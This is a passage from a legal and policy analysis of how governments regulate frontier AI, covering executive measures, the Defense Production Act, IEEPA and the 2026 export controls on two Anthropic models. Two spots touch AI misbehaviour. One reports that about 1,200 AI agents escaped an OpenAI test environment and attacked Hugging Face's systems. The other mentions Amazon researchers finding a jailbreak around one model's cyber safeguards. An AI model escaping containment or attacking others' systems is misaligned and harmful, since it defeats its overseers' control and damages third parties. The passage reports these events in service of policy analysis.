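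A likely reason is that the Commission had no good alternative. It has no general power to bind companies by decree, so it usually needs legislation to impose new duties on them. A deadline can push leaders to act alone only if they have the power to do so.

The EU still had difficulty fitting the law to the technology. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2025, with technical standards running late, the Commission proposed amendments to postpone the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The amendments moved those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

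Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). These powers took effect on schedule, more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, which is longer than an American presidential term.

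### China

China has no competitive national elections, and in 2018 it removed the two-term limit on its presidency. The Communist Party controls the legislature. Because China's leaders face no electoral deadline and no serious opposition to a bill, both the fixed-term and blocking explanations predict an AI statute.

China has instead governed AI largely through agency measures. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued "interim" rules on generative AI about three months after publishing a draft. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). China still has no general AI law.

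Speed is one plausible reason China regulates AI through agency measures rather than a statute. Another is that a statute adds less protection in China than in the United States, because no opposing party can take office and revoke an agency measure.

### Which explanation fits

The table compares what happened with what each explanation, taken alone, would predict. A "yes" means a general AI law by December 2026.

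| Case | What happened | Fixed terms predict | Blocking bodies predict | Speed predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | No | Yes | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the three explanations, fixed terms fits none of the five cases, blocking bodies fits one and speed fits three. The cases therefore favour speed, but that count overstates how well it explains them. Speed predicts the same result everywhere, so it cannot explain why South Korea and the EU legislated when the others did not. Tossing a coin for each case would also match at least three of the five half the time.

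Fixed terms do poorly as an explanation for reliance on executive measures, and that result is more informative, although the EU is a doubtful test and the British and Canadian tests are weaker because prime ministers' tenure is insecure. Britain and China rely on executive measures without fixed terms, while South Korea passed a statute under a president with a fixed term. A four-year term could still add to an American president's reasons for acting alone, but it is not a sufficient explanation.

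Five cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion. They are not independent, since British ministers have reportedly delayed a bill with Washington in mind. The entries could also change quickly. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Australia, another parliamentary system, announced on 10 November 2026 that it would introduce mandatory safety requirements for frontier AI companies. It also reports that Australia proposed a regulator to enforce them. If the Australian parliament passes the requirements, there will be a case in favour of fixed terms.

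It is also easy to find a new explanation that fits the five cases better than any of the three in the table. One is that governments avoid binding laws when they have a leading AI company at home to protect. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so this explanation correctly predicts no general law in China and Britain, and laws in South Korea and the EU. It matches four of the five cases and fails only for Canada. But it was made up after the results were known, and five cases are too few to tell whether it is right.

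## Applying older statutes to frontier AI

Without a general law on frontier models, officials who want to bind AI companies have turned to laws written for other purposes, such as producing weapons or imposing sanctions. A stretched statute is an older law that officials apply to something its drafters did not have in mind. Such a use may or may not be lawful.

The practice is much older than AI. In 1899 Congress banned dumping refuse in navigable waters where it might obstruct ships. In December 1970 President Richard Nixon used that ban to create a national permit system for water pollution. Michael Herz recounts in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, that the system never quite took hold. In 1972 Congress replaced it with a permit programme in the Clean Water Act.

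Some older statutes apply to AI without being stretched. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices of any kind. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions a 2023 case in which the FTC used the act against a company that had exaggerated what its AI tools could do. The ban was meant to stop companies from misleading customers, whatever the product. At the other extreme, some actions have no statutory basis at all, like Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A stretched statute lies between these extremes. Its wording arguably covers the new case, but the government is using it for a purpose, or on a scale, that Congress probably never considered. These are differences of degree, and much of the litigation is about where a policy falls.

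### Why agencies use old laws

*Old Statutes, New Problems*, by the law professors Freeman and Spence (2014), is the best-known defence of the practice. It argues that as the parties in Congress grow further apart and moderates disappear, coalitions large enough to pass a bill can change fewer existing policies. When a new problem arises, the responsible agency must either adapt the law it has or leave the problem alone. An agency that adapts its law has less reason to fear that Congress will override it. The president gains influence over the agency, and the courts become the main check on both.

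Freeman and Spence take their examples from energy and the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Clean Air Act, which Congress had not substantially changed for more than 20 years, to limit greenhouse gases. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used a 1935 law on fair electricity rates to bring wind power into wholesale markets. Freeman and Spence found that both agencies were bold at times but rarely reckless. The agencies gathered evidence, took public comments and dropped some of their more ambitious ideas, because congressional committees could still cut their budgets and judges could overturn their rules.

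Some lawyers think courts should read old statutes narrowly so that Congress has to decide. They can cite the Supreme Court's 2000 ruling that the Food and Drug Administration had no power to regulate tobacco, because Congress granted that power nine years later. Freeman and Spence reply that the agency's own investigation of the industry had changed the public debate, so Congress might not have acted if the agency had waited.

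They also dispute that a narrow reading is more democratic. An earlier Congress chose the agency to administer the statute, and today's Congress has no better claim to say what the old words mean unless it passes a new law. When it cannot pass one, a narrow reading merely preserves the status quo, which voters may not want either. They conclude that judges should give agencies more room when Congress is deadlocked. Wallach (2013) argues in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* that judges already tend to do this, but warns that old wording often fits new problems badly.

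Only part of this defence carries over to AI. It depends on an expert agency that has a mission from Congress and follows an open procedure, but no agency administers a statute on frontier models. The Defense Production Act and the main emergency powers law give powers to the president, who may have no particular expertise. Much AI policy has also come through letters and agreements on which the public had no chance to comment.

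### How courts test a stretched statute

When Freeman and Spence wrote, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may draw on an agency's expertise, but they no longer have to accept its reading when a statute is ambiguous.

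Congress can still leave a choice to the executive, for example by authorising "appropriate" measures. A court then decides how far the delegation extends and whether the government stayed within it. This helps the government under statutes that explicitly grant discretion, as parts of the Defense Production Act do, but not when an agency claims a new power based on an ambiguous phrase.

Large claims of power face a further test, the major questions doctrine. If the government claims a power of great economic or political importance, it must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and a merely possible reading of the text is not enough. Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed the main cases in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court had refused to let:

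- the Education Department cancel $430 billion of student loans under a power to "waive or modify" the rules of aid programmes;
- the EPA push the country away from coal under a power to identify the "best system of emission reduction";
- the workplace safety agency impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people under a power to ensure safe working conditions.

The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has not defined how important a policy must be to trigger the doctrine, or settled whether the doctrine is a strict rule or one of several considerations in interpreting a statute.

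*Learning Resources* concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on a power to "regulate" foreign "importation", two words that are 16 words apart in the statute. By the time the case was decided, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

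On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. All six justices in the majority read the text the same way. IEEPA gives the president a long list of powers, such as blocking and prohibiting transactions, and none of them involves raising revenue. The government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA's power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

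Only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs and that the sums at stake were far larger than in previous cases. They rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, and rejected one for foreign affairs on the narrower ground that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to set tariffs in peacetime. The other three justices in the majority, led by Elena Kagan, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

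### What the tariff ruling implies for AI

The Regulatory Review argues that the major questions doctrine looks weaker after this split. That helps a president who wants to read a statute broadly, but only a little, because the three justices who saw no need for the doctrine still ruled against the government, and the Court's earlier decisions applying it remain in force.

The ruling poses the greatest risk to a domestic licensing scheme. If a president used a Cold War statute to require permission before anyone trained or released a frontier model, the economic stakes would be huge, the statute's wording would be old and general, and the use would be unprecedented. The Court has treated each of these as a warning sign. A duty to report test results would be much easier to defend because it affects a few companies and doesn't stop any of them from releasing a model.

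Controls on foreign access to AI are also legally more secure. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine, and Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to foreign-affairs powers other than tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block or prohibit transactions under IEEPA, which presidents have used for decades.

### The Defense Production Act

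Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could get the supplies it needed for the Korean War. The act had seven parts, or titles. In 1953 Congress let four expire, including powers to seize property and control prices, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The surviving titles let the president put certain contracts first (Title I), subsidise production (Title III) and use various other powers (Title VII).

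The reach of all three depends on what counts as "national defense". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, traces how the definition grew. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems. An AI model that could disable a power grid is therefore much closer to what the Act covers today than to what it covered in 1950.

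#### Information from developers

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, in Title VII, lets the president demand reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be for administering the Act or studying American industry. The Commerce Department exercises this power and has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. It last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

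Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was the main authority behind the reporting duty in Biden's Executive Order 14110. It does not require a regulation, so the Commerce Department could demand reports before writing one. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the department was telling companies to report their safety tests by 29 January 2024. The department did not publish the terms of these early demands. More than seven months later, it proposed a rule that would have turned them into a regular public obligation, but Biden's officials never finished it.

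Mehra argues that Biden stretched the Act too far. In her view, it exists to secure supplies of critical goods, and presidents have mostly used it for shortages in a crisis, whereas Biden's order dealt with speculative dangers and social problems. She also thinks Trump exceeded the Act when he kept meat plants open during the pandemic, and that Biden did so when he used it to speed up production of baby formula in 2022.

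The Institute for Law & AI found the main public objections legally weak. One objection was that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, but requiring information doesn't restrict anything. The institute still considered the use unusual because earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, while Biden wanted reports indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected to using section 705 to gather industrial data in peacetime, which he considered an intrusion on private business.

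Mehra's argument is weakest on the purpose of Biden's order. She accepts that the wording of section 705 could plausibly support the reporting duty, but argues that the duty had little to do with defence. The passages she cites, on fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content, come from the order's introduction and general principles. The duty itself covered only models that might help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks, which fits the current definition of national defence fairly well. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order.

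#### Priorities and allocations

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can rate a contract DO or DX. The supplier must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before DO orders. Title I also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence.

The Institute for Law & AI describes how a president might use these powers to create a partial licensing system for AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work ahead of training dangerous models. The institute called this use unprecedentedly aggressive and thought it unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even during the pandemic, officials used priority ratings to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from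 making something.

In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about the terms of use. Using a priority rating to make Anthropic serve the military before other customers would have been an ordinary use of Title I. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that a model retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government could have replied that a private company's terms cannot override a defence need. The Pentagon turned to supply-chain law instead, so no court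 has ruled on these arguments.

#### Agreements between competitors

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If the leading AI companies agreed to slow down so that safety research could catch up, they could face lawsuits for restricting output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Existing safe harbours for joint research would protect them only in part.

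Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the president has initiated. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* lists the conditions. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chairman, must find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that nothing less restrictive would work. The government must ordinarily hold the planning meetings in public and publish the agreement. Companies lose the protection if they go beyond the agreement's terms or set out to break antitrust law. No published court decision addresses how far the protection extends.

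In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI suggested using section 708 for agreements to pause or pace the training of frontier models. Trump has used it twice in his second term, for makers of munitions and of nuclear fuel, but not for AI. In 2026 AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

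The main obstacle to using section 708 for AI is therefore political. There is also a legal difficulty, since both of Trump's agreements were meant to increase production and a pacing agreement would reduce it. A president would have to show that slower AI development serves national defence, which would be easier after a serious cyberattack by an AI system.

#### The sunset clause

Most of the Defense Production Act is subject to a sunset clause, which means it expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times. The latest long renewal, in 2018, ran until 30 September 2025. The temporary powers then lapsed until November, when Congress extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress extended them again, to 30 September 2026, in the annual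 defence bill, according to the Service's 2026 report of the same title.

Congress again put off a longer decision with a stopgap budget law in early September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* reports that the law extended a range of expiring programmes, including defence production. Authority granted under the law generally ends by 11 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

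A pending bill would renew the Defense Production Act for five years and change some of its powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The bill would generally limit the president's control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. That limit would weaken any plan to license AI developers by rationing their chips.

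Section 708 has no expiry date, but section 705 and the main powers of Title I do. An AI reporting system built on section 705 could lose its legal basis because of an unrelated budget dispute, even if the president and most of Congress supported the system. An executive order can partly fill the gap during a lapse. When the Act expired in October 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, George H. W. Bush issued an order that imitated some of its provisions.

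### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA gives the president broad control over transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, but presidents do so freely. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis.

Biden relied on IEEPA for the rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. He used the emergency that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, rather than declaring a new one over AI. The Institute for Law & AI noted that this use of IEEPA caused much less controversy than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. A likely reason is that IEEPA is meant for controlling dealings with foreigners, and Biden was only applying it to a new technology.

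The institute also described how a president could use IEEPA to create a partial licensing system. American developers might have to pass a safety evaluation before selling access to their models abroad, and foreign developers before selling in the United States. The system would not cover an American company that served only American customers unless a foreign party had some interest in the transaction.

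The president may not use IEEPA to restrict personal communications or the exchange of "information" and "informational materials", such as books, films and news. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer could plausibly argue that model weights, which can be sent over the internet, are information. The government could reply that weights convey nothing to a human reader and only make a computer do something, which makes them more like a machine part. The institute raises this point about weights in discussing free speech, and it would apply here too. The institute considered the scope of the exception unsettled.

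In the nearest precedents, two federal judges in 2020 blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because they thought the videos people shared probably fell under an exception for informational materials. A chatbot that sends text to foreign users looks somewhat similar. Export-control law generally does not cover published material, but it has no identical exception, which may be one reason officials have preferred it for model weights.

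### What a 2024 survey expected

The Institute for Law & AI ranked existing laws by how useful they might be for tracking and licensing frontier AI. The Defense Production Act came first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC Act. The table compares the institute's July 2024 forecasts with events up to December 2026.

| Authority | Forecast in July 2024 | What happened |
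|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Already in use to track AI development; reasonably likely to be used again | Biden's use ended in January 2025; the Pentagon reportedly threatened a new one in 2026 |
| Export controls | Already in use for chips; new uses likely soon | Commerce controlled model weights in a rule it never enforced, tightened some chip rules and restricted access to a model |
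| IEEPA | Already in use for checks on cloud customers | Commerce never finished the rule |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Unlikely to be used | No president has used it on AI |
| Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely in some form | Trump issued orders and a memorandum on the terms of AI contracts |
| FTC Act | Unlikely for licensing; somewhat likely for tracking | The FTC opened an investigation of leading developers in 2026 |

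Section 606(c), a 1934 provision, lets the president shut down radio stations in an emergency, as well as devices that emit radio waves and could help an enemy navigate. Read literally, it might cover the computers in a data centre. The institute included it in its survey for completeness but doubted that a court would accept that reading.

The forecasts hold up fairly well, especially on export controls and contracts, though some were so loose that they could hardly fail, such as the prediction that officials would use funding conditions "in some capacity". The ranking was less accurate, because the institute put the Defense Production Act first and export controls have since shaped AI policy much more. The institute also gave no section to the supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. It concentrated on laws that could make AI safer, and so paid less attention to laws officials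 could use to punish a developer in a dispute over something else.

### Are the old statutes enough?

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are trying to escape laws that already apply to them. She says they are announcing plans to build "illegally dangerous products" while asking for immunity from antitrust law, for their own regulator and for federal law to displace state laws (preemption). If she is right, a special AI statute could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. Another advantage of general laws is that Congress does not need to update them for each new kind of model.

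The Trump administration also prefers existing law, though partly because it opposes new regulation. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into whether leading AI companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said the force would base standards for developers on existing criminal and civil law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

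An incident in July 2026 shows the limits of this approach. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main federal anti-hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a crime if nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Product liability law deals mainly with products already on the market, but most of the agents ran on an internal research model. Hugging Face might have a better claim for negligence, but it would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable for a kind of accident with almost no precedent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that act this way.

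Lawsuits also come after the harm. They may deter a company from taking risks, but officials cannot use them to find out that a dangerous model exists or to stop its release. The Institute for Law & AI said that existing law could not support a full licensing system for frontier models, even after searching for every statute that might help. Building one would be even harder after *Loper Bright* and *Learning Resources*.

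The administration may need more than general liability law. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has said that companies are responsible if their products hack websites. But the task force is also considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027. Unless Congress passes a law, one of the most likely legal bases for mandatory reporting is section 705, which Biden used for his reporting requirement.

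Old statutes are most useful for collecting information, controlling dealings with foreigners and punishing deception, and least useful for deciding whether an American company may train or release a model. They also give little guidance on what the government should try to achieve. For example, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the dangers of their models. Two years later, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the same law against a developer for limiting how the military could use its models.

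## Export controls on access to an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States, from using two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The American government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export law is usually one of the government's safer tools, because it concerns dealings with foreigners. But the developer, Anthropic, had not sent copies of either model to anyone abroad. Customers sent requests over the internet and received answers, and it is doubtful that this counts as exporting a model.

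### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strict filters to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

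In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

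Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but within hours the company withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. Reddie suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but the practical explanation is still credible. R Street, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people sign up for such services with an email address and can easily disguise their location.

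Company staff and officials then talked for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", mostly large American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so the partners did not have to sort their staff by nationality. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

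On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. At first it restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations, while it worked with the government on widening access.

### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account of the government's position. He claimed that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls.

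Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and its results as minor. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The company said that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over findings like this "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

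Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Most of the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back on sale and had recently filed to list its shares. The government published no evidence that outsiders could check against Anthropic's. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

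More evidence might not have settled the dispute, because the two sides seem to have applied different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and testing only whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. There is a serious argument for the second test, since a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that the capability is new may mean acting too late. But almost every frontier model could fail that test, because almost every one can do something that officials could call sensitive.

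Commerce did not restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain under either test. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in court against the Pentagon. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That would explain why officials singled out Anthropic, but the company said they had never raised the matter.

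### How export-control law works

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, is the permanent statutory basis for the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations. They apply to civilian goods with possible military uses, and to software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item.

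The Commerce Control List gives sensitive items codes that determine which destinations require a licence. Separate controls depend on who will use an item and for what, and can apply even to items not on the list. The Commerce Department used one of these end-use controls against Anthropic, imposing it through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company.

The department had mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025. Such letters typically concern dealings with particular foreign parties, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce had not used one before to cut off every foreign national.

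An export ordinarily means sending an item out of the country. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

"Release" includes letting someone read plans or specifications, explaining controlled technology aloud and giving hands-on training. An engineer in a California laboratory can therefore export a design to China by explaining it to a Chinese national there. But the foreign person must learn something about the technology for this to count as a release. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily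 a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access.

The deemed-export rule can be awkward for companies that hire from abroad. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the rule for this reason. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports in his letter.

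### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick cited a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* restricts exports that could help the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries. Under it, Commerce can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that a listed country's military intelligence will use them or obtain them through someone else. This power suits an emergency because Commerce can act by private letter, has to find only a risk, and can restrict any item that falls under the regulations.

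The order's breadth is a problem because the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick restricted access for nationals of every country, including close allies. The government's best answer is that a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from anywhere under a false name, so a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade. That is a reasonable argument for looking beyond China, but it would equally justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service.

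The definition of "military-intelligence end use" is also narrow. It covers work on weapons and certain other military items, such as developing, operating or repairing them, in support of a military intelligence service. Lutnick did not identify any such use for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but officials review applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

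Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It is especially useful to the government because Congress expressly approved the use of letters. The text on FindLaw allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

That power, however, applies only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Commerce could not have held a comment period on these two models in the three days after their launch, so it would have to show that it had already identified a broader category that included them. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the required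 process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it.

### What was exported?

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. Rozenshtein identifies three things the government might have been trying to control, and the order's reach depends on which of them counts as an export.

| Possible export | What the foreign person receives | When Anthropic would need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself, in a form that can be copied and run | Before sending weights abroad or giving some employees access to them |
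| Particular outputs | An answer that contains controlled information | Before giving answers of that kind to foreign nationals |
| Access to a running model | The ability to send requests and get answers | Before serving any foreign national |

### The weights

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, the files that let anyone with enough computing power run a separate copy of the model. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, had already treated weights as something the Commerce Department could control. If Anthropic had sent the weights to a laboratory in Beijing, that would clearly have been an export.

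Anthropic's ordinary customers never received the model's weights. A control on weights alone would have mainly affected employees who worked directly with them and were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Even the rule for employees may not cover model weights. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts sharing technology or source code with a foreign person in the United States as an export, "but not object code". Like object code, weights are numbers that a computer processes and people cannot simply read, so a company could argue that the rule excludes them too. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by classifying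 weights as technology. The Harvard essay also concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's design together make up the whole working model.

### Particular outputs

The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a user the information needed to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, that answer might qualify. This reading avoids any dispute over whether a release took place, because the user receives the answer.

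However, it would not support a ban on the whole model, because most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. A user in Paris who asks for help with a cover letter, for example, receives no sensitive technology. Lutnick restricted the models by name, without describing any type of answer or saying which controlled items the answers might help someone build.

To justify a complete ban because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate those answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could. The Harvard essay raises another problem. An answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so a ban on asking restricts potential access to information, and Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

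### Access to a running model

The order makes most sense if access to a model is itself an export. The best argument for this reading starts from the law's purpose, because a foreign intelligence service that can use a model whenever it likes gets much of the benefit of owning it. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern.

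Distillation strengthens this argument because enough access to a model could give a competitor abilities it would keep after losing access. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of the original model's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models.

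The wording of the regulations, however, suggests that giving a customer access to a model is not an export. The customer sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has revealed the technology inside it. The Commerce Department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A foreign company that rents time on an American computer uses the computer but does not receive it as an export, and using a model over the internet looks much the same.

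The Harvard essay argues, by analogy with object code, that the possibility of distilling a model should not make access to the model a release. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. The regulations still do not treat sharing object code with a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export.

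The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code. The object-code exception also applies only inside the United States, and sending a program abroad is still an export. But Fable 5's foreign customers did not receive a program in any form. Concern about distillation would also be a reason to limit very heavy use, since a few questions from one person cannot reproduce a frontier model.

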